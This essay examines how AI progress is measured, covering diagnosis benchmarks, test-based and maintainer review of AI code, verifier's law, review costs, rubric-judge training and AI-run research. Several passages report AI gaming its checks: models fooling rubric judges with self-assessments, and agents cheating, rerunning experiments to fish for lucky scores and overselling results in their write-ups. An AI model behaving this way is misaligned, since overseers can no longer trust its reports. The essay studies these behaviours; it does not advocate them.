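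The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, argues that METR is measuring the wrong thing for finding out when AI will automate programming jobs. Because most software work needs a lot of context, the blogger thinks METR should compare AI with people who know the code, on tasks that need that knowledge. This seems right for a company thinking about replacing its programmers. But the cookware shop has no programmers and would hire a stranger, so the relevant comparison is the four hours it would pay the stranger for.

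Longer tasks may also give an AI system time to learn the context. Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work as a milestone partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. A system that can do month-long tasks might be able to learn a company's context as they do. But unlike an employee, an agent that keeps no memory between jobs would have to learn it again each time.

### Diagnosis by asking questions

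AI systems can do very well at tasks that aren't self-contained. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. The system got 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, while generalist physicians with reference materials got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

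*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the system, describes how the test on the journal's cases works. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A separate AI model has the complete case file and reveals only what each request covers. It turns down vague requests, such as "blood work" instead of a specific blood test.

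One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's model o3, working alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In MAI-DxO, one model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading theory while another objects to wasteful tests. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted swallowing it, a test confirmed this, and the total cost was $795.

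The panel accounts for only a small part of the system's lead over physicians. In 2025, o3 alone got 78.6% of the cases right, and the panel raised this to 81.9%. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) likewise attributes most of the lead to the underlying models. The panel's main benefit was reducing the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

Agents did far worse when they had to ask for missing information in HiL-Bench's programming tasks. A likely reason is that doctors know most of the possible questions in advance. Medical training includes standard ways to take a history and examine a patient, and tests have standard billing codes. Nori and colleagues could match more than 98% of the requested tests to such a code, but there is no code for a question like whether a pan will crack a glass lid.

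Every precise question about a simulated patient also gets an answer. If somebody orders a test that isn't in the original case, the second model makes up a plausible result. Every patient has a condition that the journal's doctors identified, so the benchmark can't measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a healthy person. Nori and colleagues also left out much of what a doctor has to know about working in a particular hospital, such as which tests it can do, how long results take and what the insurer will authorise.

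Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised older medical tests for giving the AI too much help. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," King said in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO's cases improve on this because the system has to find most of the facts itself. It has not yet had to handle a patient who misremembers or a laboratory that loses a sample, but it may well face both in its next test, in which Microsoft and a Boston hospital plan to have it sort patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency.

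### Irrelevant material

The second model in the diagnosis test originally replied "Not Available" when a result wasn't in the file. Nori and colleagues changed this because the doctor could infer from the reply that the question wasn't leading toward the diagnosis. Self-contained tasks often give similar hints about what is relevant, because the setter chose what to include. A contestant who solves the parcel problem without using the maximum weights has good reason to recheck the solution.

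At work, most of the available material is irrelevant to the task. The cookware shop's server has five years of price lists, three drafts of the restaurant agreements and an email in which the owner proposes a €6 fee. The developer has to decide which of these still apply. The benchmark APEX-Agents imitates this with cluttered file systems.

Even a little irrelevant information used to mislead models. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems. In a problem about how many kiwis somebody had picked over three days, the remark was that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Such remarks lowered the models' accuracy by up to 65%.

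Today's leading models are far better at arithmetic, but out-of-date material can still cause them trouble in longer jobs. In SWE-Shift, coding tasks changed midway, and the dialogue from before the change caused problems. Giving an agent more of a company's records can therefore make it worse at a job, unless it can tell which records are out of date.

### Memory, file access and company-wide search

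File access and company-wide search mainly help an agent with facts that somebody has written down. They can also show the agent that it needs to ask a question, as the databases did in HiL-Bench.

An agent also has to use the information it can access. Kwa and colleagues found that the models of the time tended to assume they already knew how to do a task. In one test, the instructions mentioned a local file that explained how to use some software. The agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after an error. In an office, a wrong guess may not produce an error. If the developer's program charges a restaurant €7 by mistake, it will keep running normally, and the developer may not learn of the mistake until the restaurant complains.

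Search won't find the sales manager's promise unless somebody mentioned it in an email. An agent with memory could learn of the promise once and use it in every later job. It could also store corrections, such as that the accountant needs a week's warning. In time, its memory would cover much of what the staff know but have never had a reason to say.

It is less clear how well stored files and corrections can teach a model somebody's taste. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite an article the researcher had already published. Claude had the data and earlier articles as examples of the style. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions it was supposed to cover. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in all, Claude had added the graphs, but the writing was still stilted and had many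 inaccuracies. The researcher preferred to start from scratch.

The researcher thought that Claude lacked information about their writing preferences and also struggled with data analysis and graphs. A newer model would probably do better at the analysis and graphs, and remembering the forty comments would give it a better start on the next article. But the comments contain only the preferences that the researcher managed to put into words. The model would have to infer the others from Epoch AI's published articles, which contain far less text than the internet.

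## Answer keys, automatic graders and human acceptance

Suppose the developer has built the €7 flat fee, with exceptions for the restaurants, and the owner wants to know whether it is right. A short program can put a hundred made-up orders through the checkout and confirm within a second that the shop charges €7 for each. Someone would need a morning to read the agreements and confirm that every restaurant with a deal still gets free shipping, and they could still miss the promise the sales manager made over the phone. The owner would have to watch sales for months to find out whether customers prefer the flat fee, and even then the result might be due to Christmas.

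A result is more verifiable when checking it is cheaper, quicker and more reliable, but a check can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, the owner could look over the checkout page in ten seconds but wouldn't notice that one restaurant was missing. An unreliable check may accept bad work or reject good work. SWE-bench's tests rejected good work when they required a function name that the issue never mentioned.

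In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the effort of checking a solution with the effort of finding one. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli on the spot, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. A layperson can see that the photos on a website like Instagram load, but not whether strangers can read private messages, so Wei's example of a layperson quickly verifying that such a site works properly is less convincing.

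Anybody can grade a competition problem with an answer key, or check code with a good set of tests. Somebody has to prepare the key or the tests in advance, as the setter of the parcel problem did. That effort is worthwhile for a problem that thousands of people will attempt.

### Training against a checker

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easier to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of just passing or failing.

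Wei uses "proportional" figuratively and doesn't measure either quantity. The main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade had the first four properties, and AI has solved most of those benchmarks. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without these properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore can't show how AI does on tasks that are hard to check.

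The better argument for the law is the way companies train their models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, one round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The training program gives the model a task, such as the parcel problem.
2. The model writes several solutions, say eight, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
3. A checker runs each solution on the hidden tests and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
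4. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it becomes more likely to write solutions like the ones that passed.

The program repeats this over many thousands of tasks. Nobody has to show the model how to solve them, because the checker only has to detect whether an attempt succeeded.

For problems with a single final answer, *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as 1 if the model's answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward over a set of tasks is the share the model answered correctly, which is its benchmark score. Training uses the same rewards to update the model, so a checker that makes a task easy to use in a benchmark also makes it easy to train on.

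One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon study wrote in a post for METR that anything a program can grade can become a training environment, and that AI companies already train extensively in such environments. To keep automatically graded tasks from overstating real-world performance, a benchmark maker has to make them more realistic than the companies' own tasks, which is hard. Even if no company trains on the benchmark itself, practice on similar tasks raises the score.

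Training requires a checker, but the model also has to succeed occasionally. If all eight attempts in a group fail, there is no better attempt to learn from. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will have at least one success in only about 8% of its groups of eight. Andrej Karpathy adds that the task must be resettable, so that the model can start again, and efficient enough to allow many attempts. A program can run a test checkout ten thousand times, but the shop can't send its restaurant customers ten thousand versions of an invoice to find out which ones make them angry.

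*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as areas with suitable checkers. It argues that a model can't exploit a fixed checker the way it can exploit a learned one, so the only danger is that an incorrect solution passes. That danger is substantial in software.

### Code that passes its tests

In an open-source project, a maintainer usually decides whether to merge a code change (add it to the project's code). In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

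METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and 265 of them had passed its tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, but METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient.

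The same maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They judged these changes to be 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so most of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches. A maintainer's decision is evidently an unreliable check too, and METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%.

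After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of the AI's attempts passed the tests and about 23% were good enough to merge, or 33% after the adjustment. Before the adjustment, the maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human-written ones.

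The baseline comes from only 47 human-written changes, and METR's margin of error for the gap doesn't include the resulting uncertainty. The true acceptance rate for human code could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. That is still large. The gap also differed by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed pytest's changes, so its larger gap may partly reflect that person's strictness.

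Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some didn't properly fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could have caught the first two kinds of fault, but the tests weren't meant to measure how well the code was written. Bad writing became a larger part of the remaining problem as models improved. Claude Opus 4 made far fewer changes that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but its acceptance rate was only slightly higher because many of the additional changes that passed were badly written.

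METR also checked for the opposite mistake, in which tests reject a good change. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. OpenAI found far more such cases in its own review of the benchmark, but it looked only at tasks that its model kept failing.

Estimates of what a model can do depend heavily on how its work is checked. When tests graded the work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but when maintainers graded it, that task length fell to about 8 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but it considers the large difference between them reliable. It found only weak evidence that the gap was growing over time.

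The models may still have been able to write acceptable code. They submitted each change once, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise, and METR expects that better instructions would have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

METR had tried the idea on a smaller scale the year before. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of its changes and found none they could have merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR guessed that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, while the original jobs had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The jobs were much bigger than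 those in the later study, with human solutions averaging over 500 lines rather than about 17, and the projects had unusually high standards.

### Newer models and the standards of maintainers

The closest test of newer models comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which more than 20 maintainers turned their own standards into grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion that a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it.

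Ordinary tests check what the code does, and AI judges assess qualities such as readability. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, since a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. Another AI tool adjusts the reference tests when a valid solution uses different function names, which avoids one of SWE-bench's worst faults.

In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will reach the file, and the maintainer had made this a reason to reject the change.

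In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on FrontierCode's main set of 100 tasks, with 34.3%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 53.3% on version 1.1. They scored 45.5% and 42.8% on version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Models therefore seem to be getting better at meeting maintainers' standards as well as passing tests, although changes to the benchmark may account for part of the rise. Version 1.1 also gives zero to agents that look up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

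These scores can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates because they include partial credit for style and similar qualities, and no maintainer reviewed the finished code and decided whether to accept it.

Acceptance rates from live projects look much better, but they are weak evidence of quality. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes it studied, including many that introduced new code-quality warnings. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined a sample of 2,019 changes from developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code. Of these, 95% were merged by the developer who submitted them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Half of the merges came within half an hour. Such a merge mostly shows that the person who asked for the code was willing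 to use it.

Reviewers appear stricter when they know AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For changes that tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing if AI had written them, and 21 were more willing. METR's maintainers might therefore have rejected even more changes if they had known AI wrote them.

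### The cost of checking

Whether AI is worth using depends partly on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a job takes a person d hours, and reviewing an AI system's attempt takes r hours. The reviewer catches every error, and the person redoes rejected work from scratch. If the system succeeds with probability s, the expected time is r + (1 − s)d, so using the system saves time on average only if s is greater than r/d.

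For a 4-hour job with 1 hour of review, the system has to succeed more than 25% of the time. With 3 hours of review, it has to succeed more than 75% of the time. The expected hours of human work are:

| Success rate | 1 hour of review | 3 hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 6 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 75% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 3.4 |

If checking a system's work takes nearly as long as doing it, the system must almost always succeed to be worth using. METR says that some tasks that are hard to verify and need high reliability are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. That threshold applies to a 4-hour job that takes 3 hours and 55 minutes to review.

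When a computer can check the answer in a second, the threshold for the same job falls to 1 in 14,400, ignoring the cost of computing, so even a poor solver is useful. Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check that exploits this. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size, where a program can measure each proposal.

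The simple formula assumes a single attempt. If the person can ask for new attempts until one succeeds, and each has the same chance of success, they review 1/s attempts on average, which takes r/s hours. This is less than d only when s is greater than r/d, the same condition as before. Retrying saves more time than a single attempt when s is above this threshold, but still loses time when s is below it. In practice, retrying will help less than this, since a system that misunderstands a job once will probably misunderstand it again.

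OpenAI's GDPval shows how much review can matter. When OpenAI announced the benchmark, it said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 would make an expert only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast once the expert had reviewed its output and redone whatever failed. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 never failed. Review therefore takes about 28% as long as the job, so GPT-5 has to succeed more than 28% of the time to save any time. If it succeeds about 38.5% of the time, the two formulas above give both ends of the estimate, with 1.12 for a single attempt and 1.39 for unlimited retries.

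Rejected work often has some value, which lowers the success rate needed for delegation to save time. If fixing a failed attempt at the 4-hour job takes 2 hours instead of 4, delegation with 3 hours of review saves time at a success rate above 50% instead of 75%. With 1 hour of review, it saves time even if every attempt needs fixing. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 changes would take 42 minutes each to fix, while the original jobs had averaged 78 minutes. On those figures, an agent that never produced a mergeable change would still have saved time if instructing it and reviewing its work took less than 36 minutes per change. METR describes its estimates as very rough.

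The least realistic assumption is that the reviewer catches every error. Lijo replaces it with a model in which longer checking finds more errors, but with diminishing returns. In Lijo's example, a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find an error if there is one and 10 minutes to repair it, while an error that gets through causes a loss of 600 minutes later. The best policy is to check for about 12 minutes if the AI gets 10% of its drafts wrong, and for under a minute if it gets 1% wrong. If the error rate is below 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves.

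As long as the AI's error rate is above 0.85%, a reviewer who follows this policy lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts. Within that range, a better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the errors in the finished work. The exact result depends on how checking finds errors, and Lijo found that the rate drifts under other assumptions. Still, the result is a good reason to make work easier to check, for example by having the AI give its sources, because easier checking reduces the errors that get through.

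Reviewers may also trust the AI too much. In the same example, someone who thinks the AI makes a tenth of the errors it really makes can appear to save 12 minutes a task while losing 33.5 minutes overall, because of the errors that get through. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs containing nine figures each. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment used one AI model and no human reviewers, who may behave differently. But finding the true rate takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

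### Practice that carries over

If training with verifiable rewards only improved performance on checkable tasks, Wei's law would predict a lasting gap between those tasks and the rest. Some people think this gap is closing because models now transfer what they learn in training to tasks without a checker. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats this as an open question, but says AI may have crossed a threshold beyond which it improves at everything at once. It gives two signs of flexibility. Models have improved at puzzles from a game they had probably not trained on, and they write large programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But a computer can check the results in both cases, so these examples only show that skills transfer to unfamiliar tasks. Transfer to uncheckable tasks may be harder.

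Yin and colleagues tested the claim more directly. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the reward. They trained one copy on competition mathematics with an answer checker, and another on open-ended conversation with a reward model, an AI model trained on human preferences to score answers.

Training on mathematics raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a conversation benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with another model's, from 4.3% to 29.9%. Using the reward model to train on conversation instead raised it to 61.2%. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, still scored only 30.3%. Conversation training carried over to mathematics almost completely, as the copy trained on conversation scored 79.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics.

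This supports a weak form of the counterclaim, that practice with a checker also improves other work, but counts against the strong form, that the checker is all a model needs. It is only one kind of evidence. The model was tiny by current standards, and conversation differs from paid work. The reward model and the AI judge may also both give high ratings to qualities that a human client doesn't value, which would make the copy trained on conversation look better than it is.

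### AI judges as checkers

Developers don't have to rely on carry-over if they can build a checker for a task that lacks one. The usual method is to write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have an AI judge decide which criteria an answer meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines the reward as the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A rubric for the shop's letter to its restaurants might give 3 points for the correct date, 2 for explaining which deals continue and 1 for a friendly tone. A letter with the right date and a friendly tone but no explanation would earn 4 out of 6, or 0.67. The model is then trained on this reward in the same way as on a reward from tests.

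A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score equally badly, and partial credit makes this less common. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used criteria from financial experts to train a system that searches documents. Attempts at the same task earned different rewards in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% when the reward was pass or fail. The system's search results improved modestly, by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another.

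Rubric training can also be cheap, and its gains can carry over slightly to other tests. In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for a small training run on following complicated instructions. In a separate test, the trained model did at least as well as before on eight of nine types of instruction. A comparison using a different judge was inconclusive.

A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to please the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of real quality, the judge's biases and random noise. If the judge favours long or flattering answers, a model can raise its reward by writing more of them without doing better work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fooled the judge by adding long assessments of their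 own answers.

Researchers have some ways to detect or reduce this. *Rubric Dropout* grades each answer a second time with a stronger judge from a different family of models, and counts the criteria that only the first judge marked as met. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains with several judges and takes their disagreement into account. But the stronger judge can also be wrong, and several judges may share a bias.

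METR wrote in 2025 that the gap between passing tests and producing mergeable code would be less likely to be a fundamental barrier if AI judges worked well enough to provide rewards for training. FrontierCode scores have risen since June 2026, which is consistent with that view but also with ordinary carry-over from training on tests.

Disagreement among human experts limits how well an automatic grader can learn to match their judgments. Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader for GDPval that agreed with experts 66% of the time about which of two pieces of work was better. The experts, who spent more than an hour on each comparison, agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader is much cheaper than the experts, but a model trained on its verdicts would be learning from a grader that often disagrees with the client.

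## Problems known to have a solution, and research without that guarantee

A failed check shows that one attempt didn't work, but not whether any attempt could. If a contestant's parcel program runs for a minute instead of two seconds, the contestant knows that a faster one exists, because the setter has written it. The developer at the cookware shop has no such assurance. If flat fees of €5, €7 and €9 each either lose money or drive customers away, a different flat fee might work, or none might.

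### What a guarantee is worth

Contestants can infer a lot about the solution from the fact that somebody set the problem. Olympiad contestants know that school mathematics is enough, because the contest is for school pupils. They have an hour and a half per problem on average, so the intended solution can't be long, and it usually fits on a page. A contestant who has written six pages of algebra therefore has good reason to start again.

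The guarantee also helps contestants catch mistakes. In the problem about Confucius, they must prove that the last number doesn't depend on his choices, so a contestant who gets two different last numbers from the same blackboard must have miscalculated. A mathematician who finds an apparent counterexample to an open conjecture may also have miscalculated, but may instead have disproved the conjecture.

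A guarantee that a problem has a solution matters most after a few failures. Suppose each week's work on a solvable problem has a 20% chance of success, regardless of how many weeks have already failed. Without that guarantee, a solver who starts out thinking the problem is as likely as not to be solvable has a 10% chance in the first week, and each failure lowers the probability that a solution exists. After k failed weeks, that probability is 0.8^k / (0.8^k + 1). It is 25% after five weeks and 10% after ten, so the chance of success in the next week falls to 5% and then 2%. Unlike a contestant, this solver has to decide when to give up as well as what to try next.

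AI agents can work for a very long time on a task when it is guaranteed to have a solution and they can check their progress. In Epoch AI's programming benchmark MirrorCode, the agent gets a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The original proves that the task is possible. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, said on Epoch AI's podcast that agents keep working for many times the length of their context window because the task is precise enough for them to track their progress. The hardest program he was sure they could reproduce has about 16,000 lines of code and converts a simple text format into web pages. He guessed that an engineer without AI would need several weeks to reproduce it.

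Olympiad problems are chosen to be unlike earlier ones. The team leaders who select them search old and obscure competitions for anything similar, and drop a proposal if they find it. Pupils who have learned mathematics by copying worked examples often get nowhere with their first olympiad problems. Much paid work is more repetitive. An accountant closing the books for March does nearly the same as in February, and a developer can model most of an online shop's checkout on other shops' checkouts. An olympiad problem can therefore require more novelty than a day of office work, though usually only in how the solver combines familiar methods.

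### Open problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is like other benchmarks except that its problems aren't guaranteed to have a solution. The mathematician who contributes a problem also writes the program that checks proposed solutions. This can work when the problem asks for an object with certain properties, since a program can test the object even if nobody has seen one like it. Greg Burnham, who reviews the problems, said on the same podcast that the bottleneck is coming up with them. A suitable problem has to be unsolved, interesting and checkable, and he didn't think AI systems were very good at finding such problems.

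Epoch AI chooses problems with a reasonable chance of requiring new ideas. In August 2026, its impression from mathematicians was that AI's insights had so far all been of a kind that people regularly have. By late November, AI had settled three famous open problems.

The first was the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof, which the company's models found on 18 October. By the next day the proof was also in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians did not settle its three-dimensional case until 2025.

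The second was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to determine whether n yes-or-no choices can be made so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition involves three of the choices and is met if at least one of them goes the right way. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 0. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic each found a method that needs fewer. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its method without human input.

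The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentioned in passing that AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, with a Lean proof that came via Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

None of these problems was guaranteed to have a solution, and nobody could be sure which answer was right. Computer scientists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, so an exam might well have asked for a proof of it, and the question would have had no answer. Not knowing whether a statement is true is a fairly small handicap for an AI system, because it can look for a proof and a disproof in parallel, which at most doubles the work. The bigger risk is that it can't find either one.

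AI models can evidently solve problems without a guarantee that a solution exists. But the announcements cover only solved problems, so they don't show how often such attempts succeed. A guarantee matters less when attempts and checks take little time and effort. If 100 conjectures each had an independent 2% chance of being settled, a company that tried them all would have an 87% chance of settling at least one. It could tolerate the 98 or so failures because a proof checker rejects wrong proofs with almost no effort. The shop can't test 100 shipping fees, since each one takes weeks of sales to judge.

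Conjectures have another advantage over most practical problems. With rare exceptions, a precise mathematical statement can be proved or disproved, and a computer can check the argument in both cases. If the shop doesn't find a fee that customers will accept, it can't prove that none exists.

### Research with a fixed score

Researchers looking for a better way to train AI models don't know whether one exists, and no proof will settle the question. They can still choose in advance how to score a method, and then any improvement in the score counts as progress.

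Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten faults of language models to reduce, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, and received a score. It then posted the result for the other agents to build on.

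For each fault, the score combines results from three to five benchmarks. Each result is the fraction of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect result that the method closed. For example, raising a model from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gets zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

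The best methods reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Nobody could have guaranteed beforehand that half an hour of training would make a small model more honest, but the agents could still make progress by taking a slightly better method and improving it again.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. These covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. This is limited evidence about who is the better researcher, because the humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 scored methods. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities, so the agents had little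 to beat. But the agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests they weren't short of directions to try.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that compared AI with a more demanding human result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor to invent a training technique. The score to match came from a human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, published in a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count. But its technique made training much slower, and with similar training time, its legitimate part achieved only 15%. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Epoch AI's full report.

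These agents failed at a task people had already done. Newer models had probably read the paper during training, and they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method. Claude Fable 5.1 also began to rebuild it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. A researcher who knew the method had worked for somebody else would have suspected a fault in their own version. Contestants make the same inference when they recheck their arithmetic, but Fable 5.1 apparently didn't make it, or couldn't find the fault.

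The two studies disagree partly because they chose their human comparisons differently. Chen and colleagues compared the best of many AI attempts with human ideas that were each tried once. Epoch AI compared two AI attempts with a paper it could select because the paper's method had worked. Many other human ideas about training presumably failed and so were never available for comparison. Claude Fable 5 may also have done worse because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

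A fixed score also gives agents a reason to cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. In some of them, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Both models in Epoch AI's test similarly repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, and Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If luck alone makes scores vary, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Both models' write-ups oversold the results, so somebody had to check them by hand.

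### Judging experiments and results

Research also involves deciding which experiments to run and what their results mean. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests this part separately. It fixes the research problem and the score, and a second AI agent does all the programming, so the model only designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. Skill is measured by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score, so someone who matches an expert with half the computing counts as twice as good.

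On eight TasteVal tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as good as the best attempt by at least two human experts, meaning it needed about 43% as much computing. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is above the human level. Models can therefore judge experiments well when each result produces a score they can learn from. Sherburn also considers picking an interesting problem part of a researcher's taste, but TasteVal doesn't test that.

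*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on two research questions with no score to improve. Each was the central question of an unpublished paper that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike what it received before. Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and more for experiments, and had to write a paper worthy of a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

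They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own.

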